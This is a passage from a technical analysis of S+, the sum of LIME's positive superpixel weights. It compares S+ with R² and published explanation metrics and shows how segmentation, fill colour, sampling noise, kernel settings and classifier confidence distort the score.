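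In LIME's terms, each of those pictures is the mask whose weights add up to the top-n sum. Shah and Sheppard counted correct classifications but did not relate them to the size of the weights, so their results don't show whether pictures with higher sums are easier to recognise. But their procedure suggests a check on S+ that takes only two runs of the classifier, one on the best mask and one on the fully masked image. The difference between the two outputs is the actual rise, which one can compare with the rise that the surrogate predicts. For the majority classifier, the actual rise would be 1 and the predicted rise 1.5.

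Another option is to divide S+ by the sum of the absolute weights, which gives the positive share of all weight. This share lies between 0 and 1 and does not change if all the weights double, so it is easier to compare across pictures. But it discards the size of the effect, which S+ measures directly. An explanation with four weights of 0.001 and no negative ones has a share of 1, higher than the dog's 0.88. If every weight is zero, the share is undefined.

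| Quantity | Formula | Value for the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-weight sum | S+ | 0.75 |
| Negative-weight sum | S- | 0.10 |
| Net sum | S+ − S- | 0.65 |
| Absolute sum | S+ + S- | 0.85 |
| Top-2 sum | two largest positive weights | 0.70 |
| Positive share | S+ / (S+ + S-) | 0.88 |

The score can be reported for one picture or averaged over a test set. Averaging is the natural way to compare two settings of LIME on the same classifier. But because S+ is in the units of the classifier's output, pictures with large swings in output dominate the average. If a thousand pictures have an S+ of 0.02 and a hundred have an S+ of 1.5, the average is about 0.15, which is far from the score of either group.

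### Published measures that resemble the sum

No published study appears to use S+ by itself to score the quality of explanations. Several other measures include S+ or something close to it, and nearly all divide by that sum or a similar total.

The closest match is in *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which extends LIME to models that take images, text and measurements together. Qin, Sloan and colleagues measured how well its explanations of chest X-rays agreed with regions that radiologists had marked. For each X-ray, they took the eight superpixels with the largest positive weights, multiplied each weight by the share of its superpixel that lay inside the marked region, and divided the total by the sum of the eight weights. That denominator is the top-8 version of S+, but its size doesn't affect the result, because doubling every weight also doubles the numerator.

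Focus, a measure for comparing explanation methods, also sums positive relevance. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) made mosaics of four pictures, two of them from the class to be explained. They divided the positive relevance on those two pictures by the positive relevance on the whole mosaic. Negative values counted as zero, and LIME's explanations included only the five most relevant superpixels. If LIME gives the two pictures from that class a total positive weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2, and all superpixels are the same size, Focus is 0.75. If every weight were ten times smaller, Focus would still be 0.75, but S+ would fall from 0.80 to 0.08. The example assumes equal sizes because Focus adds up pixels, so a large superpixel counts for more than a small one with the same weight, whereas S+ counts them equally.

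Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended Focus to negative values. One of their additions, recall, divides the positive relevance in the pictures of the correct class by the positive and negative relevance in those pictures together. For an ordinary photograph instead of a mosaic, this would be the positive share, with each superpixel counted by its area. They did not calculate recall for LIME, which they grouped with the methods that provide no negative values. But LIME's regression does produce negative weights, which the usual display omits.

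*NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) scores one feature across many images, whereas S+ adds up the positive weights within one image. For each image, it multiplies the feature's absolute weight by that weight's share of the image's total absolute weight, then averages the results over the images in which the feature has a weight. This makes sense for the handwritten digits in the paper, where the pixel in a given position is always the same feature, but superpixels don't correspond from one photograph to another. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants gave 939 of 1,660 votes to NormLime's class-level pictures and 438 to LIME's. They voted on how well a picture captured a digit in general, so the result has little bearing on explanations of single predictions.

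### Evolved Explanations

*Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2020) is easy to mistake for a source of S+ because it maximises an "explanation score". That score is the R² of LIME's ridge regression, which measures how well the regression fits. The paper later also uses the term loosely for the weights of individual pixels, but never for a sum of weights.

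Their method, Evolved Explanations (EvEx), automates the search for good segmentation settings, which affect LIME's results. The same researchers had tuned these settings by hand in an earlier study, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*. The images are 96-by-96-pixel patches of lymph node tissue, and a convolutional network predicts whether the central part of a patch contains tumour. The segmentation algorithm, Felzenszwalb's, has three settings: a scale that indirectly controls the number of superpixels, the amount of blurring beforehand, and a minimum superpixel size.

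A genetic algorithm starts with 80 combinations of these settings and recombines and mutates them for up to 200 generations. To evaluate a combination, it segments the patch, runs LIME with 200 masked copies, and records three quantities:

- the fit, R², which should be high
- the largest single weight, which should be high
- the share of the patch that the superpixel with this weight covers, which should be low

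The algorithm looks for the Pareto front of these three goals instead of merging them into one score. The front consists of the combinations that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. The final explanation is the average of their heat maps.

Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues ran EvEx on eight patches with four random seeds each, 32 runs in all. The final fronts contained between 15 and 61 combinations, averaging 37. In seven of the eight patches, the region with the highest weights lay inside the area that pathologists had marked as tumour, and in the eighth it lay mostly inside. The algorithm had not used those markings. Results were fairly consistent across seeds. Where the average weight was above 0.5, the standard deviation between seeds was at most about 30% of the average. A full run on one patch took six to eight hours, mostly because of LIME.

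These results are encouraging, but they come from only eight patches, all of them tumour patches that the network had classified correctly. The study therefore can't show what EvEx highlights when the network is wrong. It also doesn't isolate the contribution of each goal, since every run used all three.

The most informative result for S+ comes from the first generation, before any evolution. Most of the 80 starting combinations already had a good fit and a large top weight, simply because their top superpixel covered between 30% and 100% of the patch. Such an explanation is nearly useless because it shows only that the tumour is somewhere in the patch, yet it does well on both measures. The method therefore needs area as a third goal. S+ has no term for area either, so it doesn't guard against these explanations.

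In a second group of starting combinations, the top superpixel also covered a large area, but its weight and the fit were close to zero. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues describe these combinations as failing to explain the classification. If the kernel and the penalty were at their defaults, the cause may instead be LIME's arithmetic. When one superpixel covers the whole patch, about half of the 200 copies are fully masked, and the default kernel gives each of those a value of only about 0.0003. Their combined influence is about 0.03, compared with a ridge penalty of 1. The penalty then shrinks the superpixel's weight to about 3% of the actual difference in output between the intact and the masked patch, and R² to about 0.06. S+ would therefore be close to zero even if the network classified the patch with complete confidence.

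Later work in this line has also kept its criteria separate. *MOXIE* (2026), which explains biomedical image classifiers, optimises fidelity to the prediction and explanation size together and keeps the trade-offs between them. By contrast, *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification by Evolving Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations* (2022) uses a single fitness function, but evaluates sets of superpixels directly with the network. Its genetic algorithm searches for the best set without LIME's random sampling. S+ also refers to a best set of superpixels, but it relies on the surrogate to find that set and to predict the effect of showing it.

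### The argument for using the sum

Nobody seems to have defended S+ in print, so the case for it has to be put together from its properties. It can start with a limitation of R², which takes no account of the size or direction of the effects. Gaudel and colleagues describe R² as the usual way to measure how closely a surrogate follows the classifier, and the manual for the R version of LIME, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, calls it the quality of the model used for the explanation.

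Two invented classifiers show how S+ can reveal a failure that R² misses. Suppose the first classifier's output for "dog" is 0.010 + 0.002 · face. A surrogate fitted without a penalty can reproduce this perfectly, so R² is 1, but the explanation accounts for a change of only 0.2 percentage points, and S+ is 0.002. Now suppose the second classifier's output is 0.60 − 0.30 · sofa − 0.20 · wall. R² is again 1, but nothing in the picture supports the class, so S+ is 0 and the standard display would have nothing to mark. If an explanation is meant to show a person which regions support the prediction, both explanations fail despite their perfect R².

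S+ also counts what people actually see, since LIME's standard display leaves out negative weights. The R version does the same by default, and omits any superpixel with a weight smaller than 0.02 in size. When Ahern and colleagues ran their survey, they showed only positive features so as not to confuse participants. A score that includes negative weights would partly judge an explanation by things its audience never sees. (By the same reasoning, the top-5 sum is better than the full one, because the Python version marks only five superpixels.)

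Another advantage is that S+ needs no ground truth, so it can be computed for any image, including unlabelled ones. Measures of overlap require someone to mark the right regions first, and these markings are scarce. Qin and colleagues could evaluate only 24 pairs of an X-ray study and a finding, because they needed confident predictions for which radiologists had marked the evidence with high certainty. Markings also show what a person considers relevant, which may differ from what the network uses.

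S+ also takes almost no extra computation, because it needs no further runs of the classifier once LIME has finished. For a picture with 100 superpixels, the deletion and insertion tests need about 200 further runs, and repeating LIME ten times to measure stability needs 9,000. This is a reason to prefer S+ to the deletion test but not to R², which LIME already calculates during the fit.

Much of this argument holds up. S+ measures the size of an effect in the units of the classifier's output, and a value near zero means that there will be little to display. But the argument does not establish that an explanation is good because it attributes a lot of support to the regions shown. If a picture contains little support for the class, a good explanation of it should have a low S+.

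S+ can also be low for unrelated reasons. In the wine example of Gaudel and colleagues, a narrow kernel reduced every weight to zero, so S+ would be zero even though the classifier used the features.

### Comparing the sum with the fit

If S+ tracked the quality of explanations, it should fall when the surrogate describes the classifier badly. The AND classifiers are a simple test of this. With a very wide kernel, each of the p superpixels in an AND classifier has a weight of 1/2^(p−1), so S+ = p/2^(p−1), while the fit is p/(2^p − 1).

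| Superpixels needed (p) | S+ | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The first two rows have the same S+, so the score gives no reason to prefer the first explanation, even though its surrogate fits the classifier better. With one superpixel, the surrogate copies the classifier exactly. With two, it misses a third of the variation and predicts 0.25 when only one of them is visible, although the classifier outputs 0.

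From the second row on, both columns decrease. Dividing one formula by the other gives S+ = R² · (2 − 1/2^(p−1)), so for these classifiers S+ always lies between R² and 2R² and never ranks two of them in the opposite order. Someone who tested the score only on cases like these might reasonably conclude that it was a rough but usable substitute for R².

Majority classifiers are a counterexample. The version with three superpixels has an S+ of 1.5 and an R² of 0.75. With five superpixels, at least three of which must be on, S+ rises to 1.88 while R² drops to 0.70. Both have higher sums than the classifier that depends on one superpixel, whose surrogate fits perfectly. So a higher sum can go with a worse fit, even when every classifier outputs only 0 or 1 and the weights have no sampling error.

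The reason lies in how the two quantities combine the weights. With a very wide kernel,

R² = Σⱼ wⱼ² / (4 · variance of f)

R² depends on the squares of the weights, and S+ on the weights themselves. One weight of 1 has the same sum as two weights of 0.5, but the squares add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. S+ is therefore the same whether the same total support is concentrated in one superpixel or spread over many. R² also divides by the variance of the output, so it does not change when all the outputs double, whereas S+ doubles with them.

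S+ can't separate AND from OR either, since their weights are identical except for a small gap created by the default kernel. With the weights in the earlier table, S+ is 1.02 for AND and 0.98 for OR in a picture with 100 superpixels, and 1.16 and 0.84 in a picture with ten. The score thus slightly favours AND, whose prediction is easier to destroy.

Parity has an S+ of 0 and an R² of 0, and both values correctly indicate that the surrogate explains none of the variation in the output. With a very wide kernel, the reverse of parity also scores 0 on both measures, yet hiding either superpixel in the intact picture lowers its output from 1 to 0. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the low sum that neither superpixel mattered for the prediction. The R² of 0 at least shows that the problem is the surrogate's fit, which means that the weights should not be trusted at all.

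Real images often have R² values closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. On scanned documents, Telnoff and colleagues measured an average R² of 0.39 with quickshift superpixels, about the same as for an AND classifier with three superpixels, and 0.22 with SLIC, about the same as for one with four or five. At these values, the weights don't describe most of the classifier's behaviour on masked copies, so S+, which adds up only weights, doesn't capture it either.

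The fit is an imperfect measure, so a disagreement with it doesn't necessarily count against S+. When Telnoff and colleagues used the boxes around printed text as superpixels, R² was 0.56. Adding the rest of the page as one more region raised it to 0.57, the best fit of all the segmentations they tried. But the area under the deletion curve, which should be small, rose from 0.03 to 0.36, the worst of all. Choosing by fit would therefore have selected the explanation that was worst at finding the regions whose removal lowers the output. Telnoff and colleagues did not report sums of weights, so we don't know whether S+ would have chosen better.

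## How the sum depends on segmentation, replacement image and sampling

If only LIME's settings change, and the classifier and image stay the same, a score for explanations should change substantially only when the explanation gets better or worse. S+ often changes for other reasons. Some of the change is random error from the choice of which segments to mask, and this error shrinks as the number of masked copies grows. But the settings also change the values that the weights converge to, and adding more copies does not remove that effect.

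### Splitting and merging superpixels

Suppose the segmentation of the dog picture merges the sofa and the wall into one background superpixel. Its weight is −0.10 + 0.05 = −0.05, and S+ drops from 0.75 to 0.70, although neither the photograph nor the classifier has changed. If all four superpixels merge into one, its weight and S+ are both 0.65.

Merging works like this for any additive classifier, meaning one whose output is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each visible patch. Take a group of patches whose positive weights add up to P and whose negative weights add up to −N. As separate superpixels, they contribute P to S+. As one superpixel, they have a weight of P − N and contribute

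max(P − N, 0) = P − min(P, N)

Merging therefore lowers S+ by min(P, N), which can't be negative, and splitting the group again raises S+ by the same amount. S+ stays the same only if no two weights in the group have opposite signs.

Splitting a segment raises S- by exactly as much as S+, because the net sum is still the difference in output between the intact and the fully masked picture. The extra detail can be useful, for example when it shows that the sofa counts against "dog" and the wall slightly for it, which a single background patch would not show. But a cut through the middle of a carpet also raises S+ if the two halves have weights of 0.30 and −0.30.

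The proof assumes that the replacement image stays the same when the segmentation changes. This is true of a fixed colour such as black, but not of LIME's default mean colours, because the mean of a small superpixel tends to be closer to the pixels it replaces. If every pixel is its own superpixel, replacing one with its mean colour changes nothing, so S+ is 0.

For a classifier that needs the whole of an object, splitting has the opposite effect. With a very wide kernel, an AND classifier whose object covers p superpixels has an S+ of p/2^(p−1). One more cut through the object multiplies this by (p + 1)/(2p), which is 1 for the first cut and less than 1 for every later one. If all the needed material ends up on one side of the cut, S+ doesn't change. (The default kernel adds a small exception: in a picture with ten superpixels, the first cut raises S+ from 1 to about 1.16.)

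The next table compares three other classifiers that output 1 for the intact object and 0 when LIME hides all of it. In the first, each visible part of the object adds its share to the output. The second outputs 1 only when every part is visible, and the third only when more than half of the object's area is visible. The segmentation cuts the object into equal pieces, and the kernel is very wide.

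| Pieces | S+, each part adds its share | S+, every part needed | S+, more than half needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.88 |

A user who doesn't already know how the network combines the parts of an object can't tell from a change in S+ whether the new segmentation is better.

The top row also describes an uninformative explanation. If one superpixel covers the whole image, there are only two possible masks, and a straight line always fits two points exactly. Without a ridge penalty, R² is therefore 1 for every classifier whose two outputs differ, and S+ is the full difference if that difference is positive. But the explanation shows only that the network's output differs between the picture and its replacement. With the default penalty and kernel, the weight shrinks to about 14% of the difference for 1,000 copies and to about 3% for 200,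 the number used in the Evolved Explanations experiments. So for the same picture and classifier, the merged dog picture would have an S+ of 0.65 without the penalty, 0.09 with the default settings and 1,000 copies, or 0.02 with the default settings and 200 copies.

### Experiments with different segmentations

In an early comparison, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect malaria in microscope images of blood cells. They took 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, each with a single visible sign of the parasite. They marked the relevant area by hand and used the Jaccard index to measure its overlap with LIME's top superpixel.

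| Segmentation | Mean overlap with the marked area |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, untuned | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 |

Every algorithm except the first quickshift version had been tuned to maximise this same overlap, so the fair comparison is between 0.89 and 0.98, and most of quickshift's apparent weakness came from its settings. The overlap also measures agreement with a person, who may have marked something other than what the network used.

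In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) cut the same photographs into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and ran LIME ten times on each version, with 1,000 copies per run. Their main example is a hyena that the network recognised with a probability of 99.46%. As the number of superpixels grew, its weights became smaller and more alike, until hardly any region stood out in the heat map. Nearly every copy of a finely cut picture has about half its superpixels hidden, and the network's output barely varied across such copies, so the regression had little variation to fit. An AND classifier would behave in the same way. In some of their 150 test images, however, the important region still stood out at 200 superpixels. Smaller weights also do not necessarily mean a smaller S+, since four times as many superpixels with a quarter of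 the weight each would have the same sum.

The number of superpixels also affects the usual tests of explanations. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much an explanation's scores change when one setting changes, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. Changing the number of superpixels in LIME moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed did. That ratio is too high for a single photograph, because they averaged over all the photographs before comparing. Averaging shrinks independent random errors by a factor of √1,735, or about 42, but does not shrink a systematic effect of the segmentation. Dividing 130.5 by 42 gives a rough estimate of 3 for the ratio on one photograph. Bansal and colleagues also pointed out that dataset averages hide how much individual explanations change.

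The placement of segment boundaries also matters. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) combined five segmentations with four versions of LIME on 100 ImageNet pictures, using about 21 superpixels per picture. Removing the highlighted regions changed the prediction for 72 to 74 pictures when the segments came from Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects, and for 33 to 44 when they came from the four conventional algorithms. For any given segmentation, switching between versions of LIME changed the count by at most two pictures. Part of Segment Anything's advantage may come from size, because its highlighted segments covered 17% to 18% of the picture, compared with 12% to 15% for the conventional algorithms. In a survey of 87 people, explanations using Segment Anything got an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the best conventional algorithm.

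S+ might have given a different result. In the table of equal pieces, an object covered by one superpixel has an S+ of 1 in every column, while an object split into five can have an S+ from 0.31 to 1.88.

### Scanned documents

Telnoff and colleagues varied the segmentation more widely. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection of greyscale scans in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They segmented the pages with quickshift, SLIC, a plain grid, the boxes that text-recognition software draws around printed text, and combinations in which a grid divides the area outside the boxes. They hid regions with black and used 100 to 8,000 copies. They also left out the ridge penalty and used a Euclidean kernel with a width of 1, so their R² values aren't directly comparable with those from LIME's defaults.

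| Segmentation | Rank stability | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
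| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Quickshift, LIME's default, has the least stable rankings and the lowest insertion score. Telnoff and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to regions that match the structure of a page, but the number of regions seems to explain stability better. The plain grid ignores the text, yet with only 16 regions it is the most stable. In the last four rows, the text boxes stay the same while the background is divided more finely, and stability falls from 0.84 to 0.62. More copies improved stability, but the finer segmentations needed more of them to reach the same level.

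Matching the text seems to matter more for insertion, where the text boxes score 0.76 and the plain grid 0.59. Even this comparison isn't quite like for like, because the text boxes leave out the blank parts of the page, so their tests hide and restore less of the page than the grid's do.

The segmentation methods also rank differently from column to column, so there is no single ranking that S+ could reproduce. Quickshift fits better than SLIC but is much less stable, and it does well on deletion but badly on insertion.

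Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes specific to a class, and earlier research found that networks often rely on these codes instead of the content. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages. With text boxes as segments, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC, the region containing the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71. The codes are small, so SLIC tends to merge them with the background.

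These 15 pages are a selected group, since text boxes had already flagged the code on each. The count therefore shows that SLIC can hide a shortcut that text boxes reveal, but not how often the reverse happens. S+ can be the same under both segmentations. Suppose a network relies only on the code and needs to see all of it. With a text box, the code's weight is 1 and S+ is 1. If SLIC splits the code between two superpixels, each has a weight of 0.5 and S+ is still 1, even though both superpixels may be mostly blank paper.

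### What LIME paints over a hidden patch

The replacement image enters S+ directly. For an additive classifier, the earlier identity for S+ becomes

S+ = f(original) − f(replacement) + S-

If the network still recognises the object in the replacement image, the first two terms nearly cancel, and the weights add up to a small number. In the husky photograph, "Eskimo dog" kept a probability of 77% when mean colours covered nearly all the superpixels, but at most 41% with black. Rashid and colleagues found a similar contrast with a photograph of an indigo bunting. With mean colours, most masked copies had an output near the top of the range, whereas black spread the outputs over the whole range. Black would probably give a higher S+ in both cases, even though black patches make a picture less like the training images than mean colours do.

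Changing the replacement colour doesn't always bring out an important patch. Lindl and colleagues filled hidden superpixels in a photograph of a band-aid in eight ways, including the superpixel's own mean colour, the mean of the whole image, the mean of the neighbours, black, and several medians. None made the band-aid the most important superpixel. One likely reason is that its outline remained visible whatever colour filled it.

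Their own method, LILI, fills each gap using LaMa, a network trained to complete damaged pictures, and it did rank the band-aid first. LILI also enlarges each gap by a few pixels. Without this margin, LaMa could restore the removed object from traces left at the edges. This happened in a picture of three rose hips, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. With a margin of eight pixels, the hips disappeared and the confidence dropped. So a margin of a few pixels can determine whether a superpixel gets a large weight or almost none.

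Lindl and colleagues compared LILI with ordinary LIME and with LIME-G, an older method that uses a weaker completion network. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the network's internal features for real and masked pictures. To measure quality, they cropped each picture to the smallest rectangle around the most important regions and had the network classify the crop. The quality score is lower when the crop is smaller and the network is more confident. Lower is better for both measures. They measured stability by how similarly ten runs ranked the ten most important superpixels, where 1 means complete agreement.

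| Method | Realism (lower is better) | Quality, best margin (lower is better) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, mean colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.889 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.74 | 0.723 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.82 | 0.852 |

LILI's masked pictures are far more realistic, but the gain in quality is small compared with the variation between pictures, where the middle half of the scores spans more than one point. The table shows each completion method with the best of four margins, chosen on the same 100 images. LILI was slightly less stable than LIME and took about 12 seconds per picture, compared with 4.4 for LIME.

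When a completion network fills in the hidden superpixels, the content it generates for one depends on which others are hidden, so a hidden superpixel no longer has a fixed appearance. Even a classifier that is linear in the pixels is then not additive in the superpixels, and the simple rule for how S+ changes when superpixels are split or merged no longer applies.

Tan and colleagues also explained the same pictures with black, white, red, blue, yellow and mean-colour fills. The Jaccard index between the lists of top superpixels from different fills stayed below 0.7, even with more than 2,000 copies. Some of this disagreement may come from the random masks, since with the kernel they used, two runs with the same fill could also differ a great deal.

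### What random masks add to the sum

Suppose a superpixel has no effect on the output, so that its true weight is 0. LIME's estimate still misses 0 by a random error ε, which is as often positive as negative. Over many runs these errors average out in the weight, but not in S+, which keeps the positive ones and counts the negative ones as zero. If ε follows a normal distribution with standard error s, the average contribution to S+ is

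E[max(ε, 0)] = s · ∫₀^∞ t · φ(t) dt = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4 s

where φ is the standard normal density.

As in the earlier estimate of sampling error, s is about 2r/√n for an unweighted fit without a ridge penalty, where n is the number of copies and r is the residual spread, the typical gap between the surrogate and the classifier. With 1,000 copies and a residual spread of 0.2,

s = 2 · 0.2/√1,000 ≈ 0.0126

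One irrelevant superpixel then adds about 0.4 · 0.0126 ≈ 0.005 to S+ on average, so 100 of them add about 0.5, which is two thirds of the S+ of the dog picture. The default kernel and penalty each change the result by only about 1%.

In general, d irrelevant superpixels add about 0.8 · d · r/√n. For r = 0.2 this gives:

| Irrelevant superpixels | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
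| 50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Superpixels with clear effects add much less to the excess. If the true weight is one standard error away from zero in either direction, noise adds about 0.08 s on average, and at two standard errors it adds about 0.01 s. Nearly all of the excess therefore comes from background patches. Summing only the five largest weights reduces the excess in the example from 0.5 to about 0.13. Some excess remains because the five largest of 100 random errors are all well above zero.

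Sampling noise seems to matter in practice. Knab and colleagues repeated each explanation 16 times with 256 copies and found that a weight varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Even if all 21 superpixels in a typical picture were irrelevant, S+ would still be about 0.09, because noise would make some of their weights positive.

Checking whether S+ stays the same across repeated LIME runs doesn't reveal the problem, because S+ can stay similar while each run marks different superpixels as support. In the example with 100 irrelevant superpixels, S+ has a standard deviation of only about 0.07 between runs, so ten runs would mostly give values between 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging S+ over a test set doesn't cancel the excess, which is positive for every picture.

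The sign changes behind this excess occur with real networks. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) ran LIME 20 times on each of 100 photographs, half of them from a collection of pets, with two networks. For one picture of an Egyptian cat, some of the five superpixels with the largest positive weights in one run had negative weights in another. To address this, *SLICE* refits the surrogate on 10,000 random resamples of the masked copies and discards every superpixel whose sign is uncertain. It also blurs hidden superpixels instead of blacking them out, using the amount of blur that gives the best fit.

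The resulting explanations were much more consistent, partly by construction, since sign consistency was one of the measures. They also did better on insertion and deletion. Discarding uncertain superpixels removes those that inflate S+ through noise. But blurring changes the picture less than blacking out patches, so the outputs vary less and the weights are probably smaller. S+ would then tend to be lower for these explanations, although they were better by most other measures. The procedure took 89 seconds per picture with Inception v3, compared with 19 for LIME.

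### Kernel width and the ridge penalty

Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet pictures. At a kernel width of 0.25, the Jaccard index for the 20 highest-weighted superpixels was only about 0.4 with over 2,000 copies, or about 11 shared superpixels out of 20. R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. Since the penalty outweighs the data at these widths with their Euclidean kernel, S+ would be close to 0 for these pictures regardless of the network's output. At a width of 5, the kernel gives the copies enough weight to affect the fit, and the superpixel weights are no longer close to 0.

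The image software's cosine kernel has a milder form of the same effect. The default penalty hardly matters at the default width, but with 100 superpixels and 1,000 copies it removes a little under a fifth of an important superpixel's weight at a width of 0.1, and nearly all of it at 0.05. Someone who narrows the kernel to make an explanation more local may therefore see S+ collapse and conclude that nothing in the image supports the prediction. Turning off the penalty only partly solves the problem. Tan and colleagues found that this made LIME slightly more stable at narrow widths, but at those widths too few copies influence the regression for it to determine the weights reliably.

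Their alternative procedure, which builds the kernel into the coin tosses, also suggests how unstable the image software is likely to be. At a kernel width of 5, its coins are almost fair and all copies count equally, much as with LIME's default cosine kernel. The Jaccard index between its top-20 lists was 0.49 with 128 copies and 0.66 with 1,024. The latter means that two lists shared about 16 of their 20 superpixels.

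High stability doesn't guarantee that an explanation is informative. At a width of 0.25, the index was 0.998 with 1,024 copies. But under the paper's formula, the chance of hiding a given superpixel in a copy at that width is only about one in nine million, so nearly every copy is identical to the original image. If the experiment followed the formula, the runs agreed because they contained almost no information about any superpixel.

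### How far fixed settings and more copies help

A defender of S+ could reply that users can avoid much of this by fixing the segmentation algorithm, fill, kernel and penalty in advance, comparing only scores obtained with the same settings, and using more copies or running LIME several times. This is sound advice for any use of LIME, and it prevents the most obvious errors, such as comparing a score from a narrow kernel with one from a wide one.

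The sum depends on how one combines repeated runs. Averaging S+ over ten runs leaves the excess of 0.5 in the earlier example unchanged. Averaging each superpixel's weight over the ten runs first, and then adding up the positive averages, reduces it to 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16. One can also use one run to select the superpixels with positive weights, then add up their weights from a second, independent run. Irrelevant superpixels then contribute nothing on average, because their errors in the second run don't depend on those in the first. The result is slightly too low if the first run misses some real support.

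Using more copies also reduces the excess, but halving it takes four times as many. At the speed Lindl and colleagues measured, 1,000 copies take 4.4 seconds, so the 100,000 needed to bring the excess down to 0.05 would take about seven minutes per picture. That is feasible for a few pictures but slow for ten thousand, and S+ then loses its main attraction, which is that it takes almost no computation.

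Changing the sampling may not solve this. Rashid and colleagues draw a new probability of hiding each superpixel for every copy, so that copies with few or many hidden superpixels come up as often as those with half. They multiply each copy's kernel value by a factor that corrects for the change. They report better fits and weights that differ more clearly from one another. But the correction reduces the influence of the unusual copies in proportion to how rare they were under the original sampling, so the limit of the weights stays the same. By their formula, 1,000 copies of a picture with 200 superpixels are equivalent to only about 125 ordinary ones, which is fewer than the number of weights to fit. Some of the better fit and greater contrast may therefore be due to noise, which would also raise S+.

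Even with fixed settings, S+ can differ between pictures because they are divided into different numbers of superpixels. Quickshift might cut a photograph of a clear sky into 40 superpixels and one of a crowded street into 150. With 1,000 copies and a residual spread of 0.2, noise alone could give the sky an S+ of about 0.2 and the street about 0.75.

Even with unlimited copies, the dog picture's S+ is exactly 0.75, 0.70 or 0.65, depending on where the segment boundaries fall. Fixing one segmentation in advance makes the scores comparable but doesn't show that it is the right one. S+ can't be used to choose the segmentation either; Evolved Explanations used the fit and other goals for that. For an additive classifier with a fixed fill colour, splitting superpixels never lowers S+, so a search for the highest S+ could keep splitting them. For an AND classifier, the same search would favour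 a single superpixel containing everything the network needs.

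## Whether the sum can compare one classifier with another

When two image classifiers are compared by their average S+ over the same test pictures, the one with the higher average may not have the better-explained predictions, even if every LIME setting is identical. LIME's weights are linear in the classifier's output, so the sum depends on how much that output changes as well as on which patches change it. Two networks can therefore rely on the same patches and make the same decisions but have very different sums.

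### How confidence gets into the sum

Suppose a network classifies pictures as "dog" or "not dog". It computes a raw score x, called a logit, and converts it to the probability of "dog" with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a positive logit means "dog". If the logit is −2 when LIME hides the dog's face and 2 when the face is visible, and no other superpixel matters, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 and S+ is 0.76. If we double all the network's logits, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.98 and S+ is 0.96. The explanation is no better, because every picture keeps its label and the face is still the only superpixel that matters.

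Greater confidence can also lower the sum. If the logit is 2 without the face and 6 with it, S+ is 0.12, and doubling the logits reduces it to 0.02 because both outputs are then close to 1. So S+ depends on how much confidence the classifier loses when LIME hides the patches.

With several patches, the scale of the logits also affects how well a linear surrogate fits. Suppose a picture has three patches and the logit is −3 plus 2 for each visible patch, so the network recognises a dog whenever at least two are visible. The table shows the results for a very wide kernel when all logits are multiplied by the same number. The last column divides S+ by the difference in output between the intact and the fully masked picture.

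| Logits multiplied by | Output with 0, 1, 2 and 3 patches on | S+ | R² | S+ / change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18, 0.38, 0.62, 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.996 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.05, 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.00, 0.12, 0.88, 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
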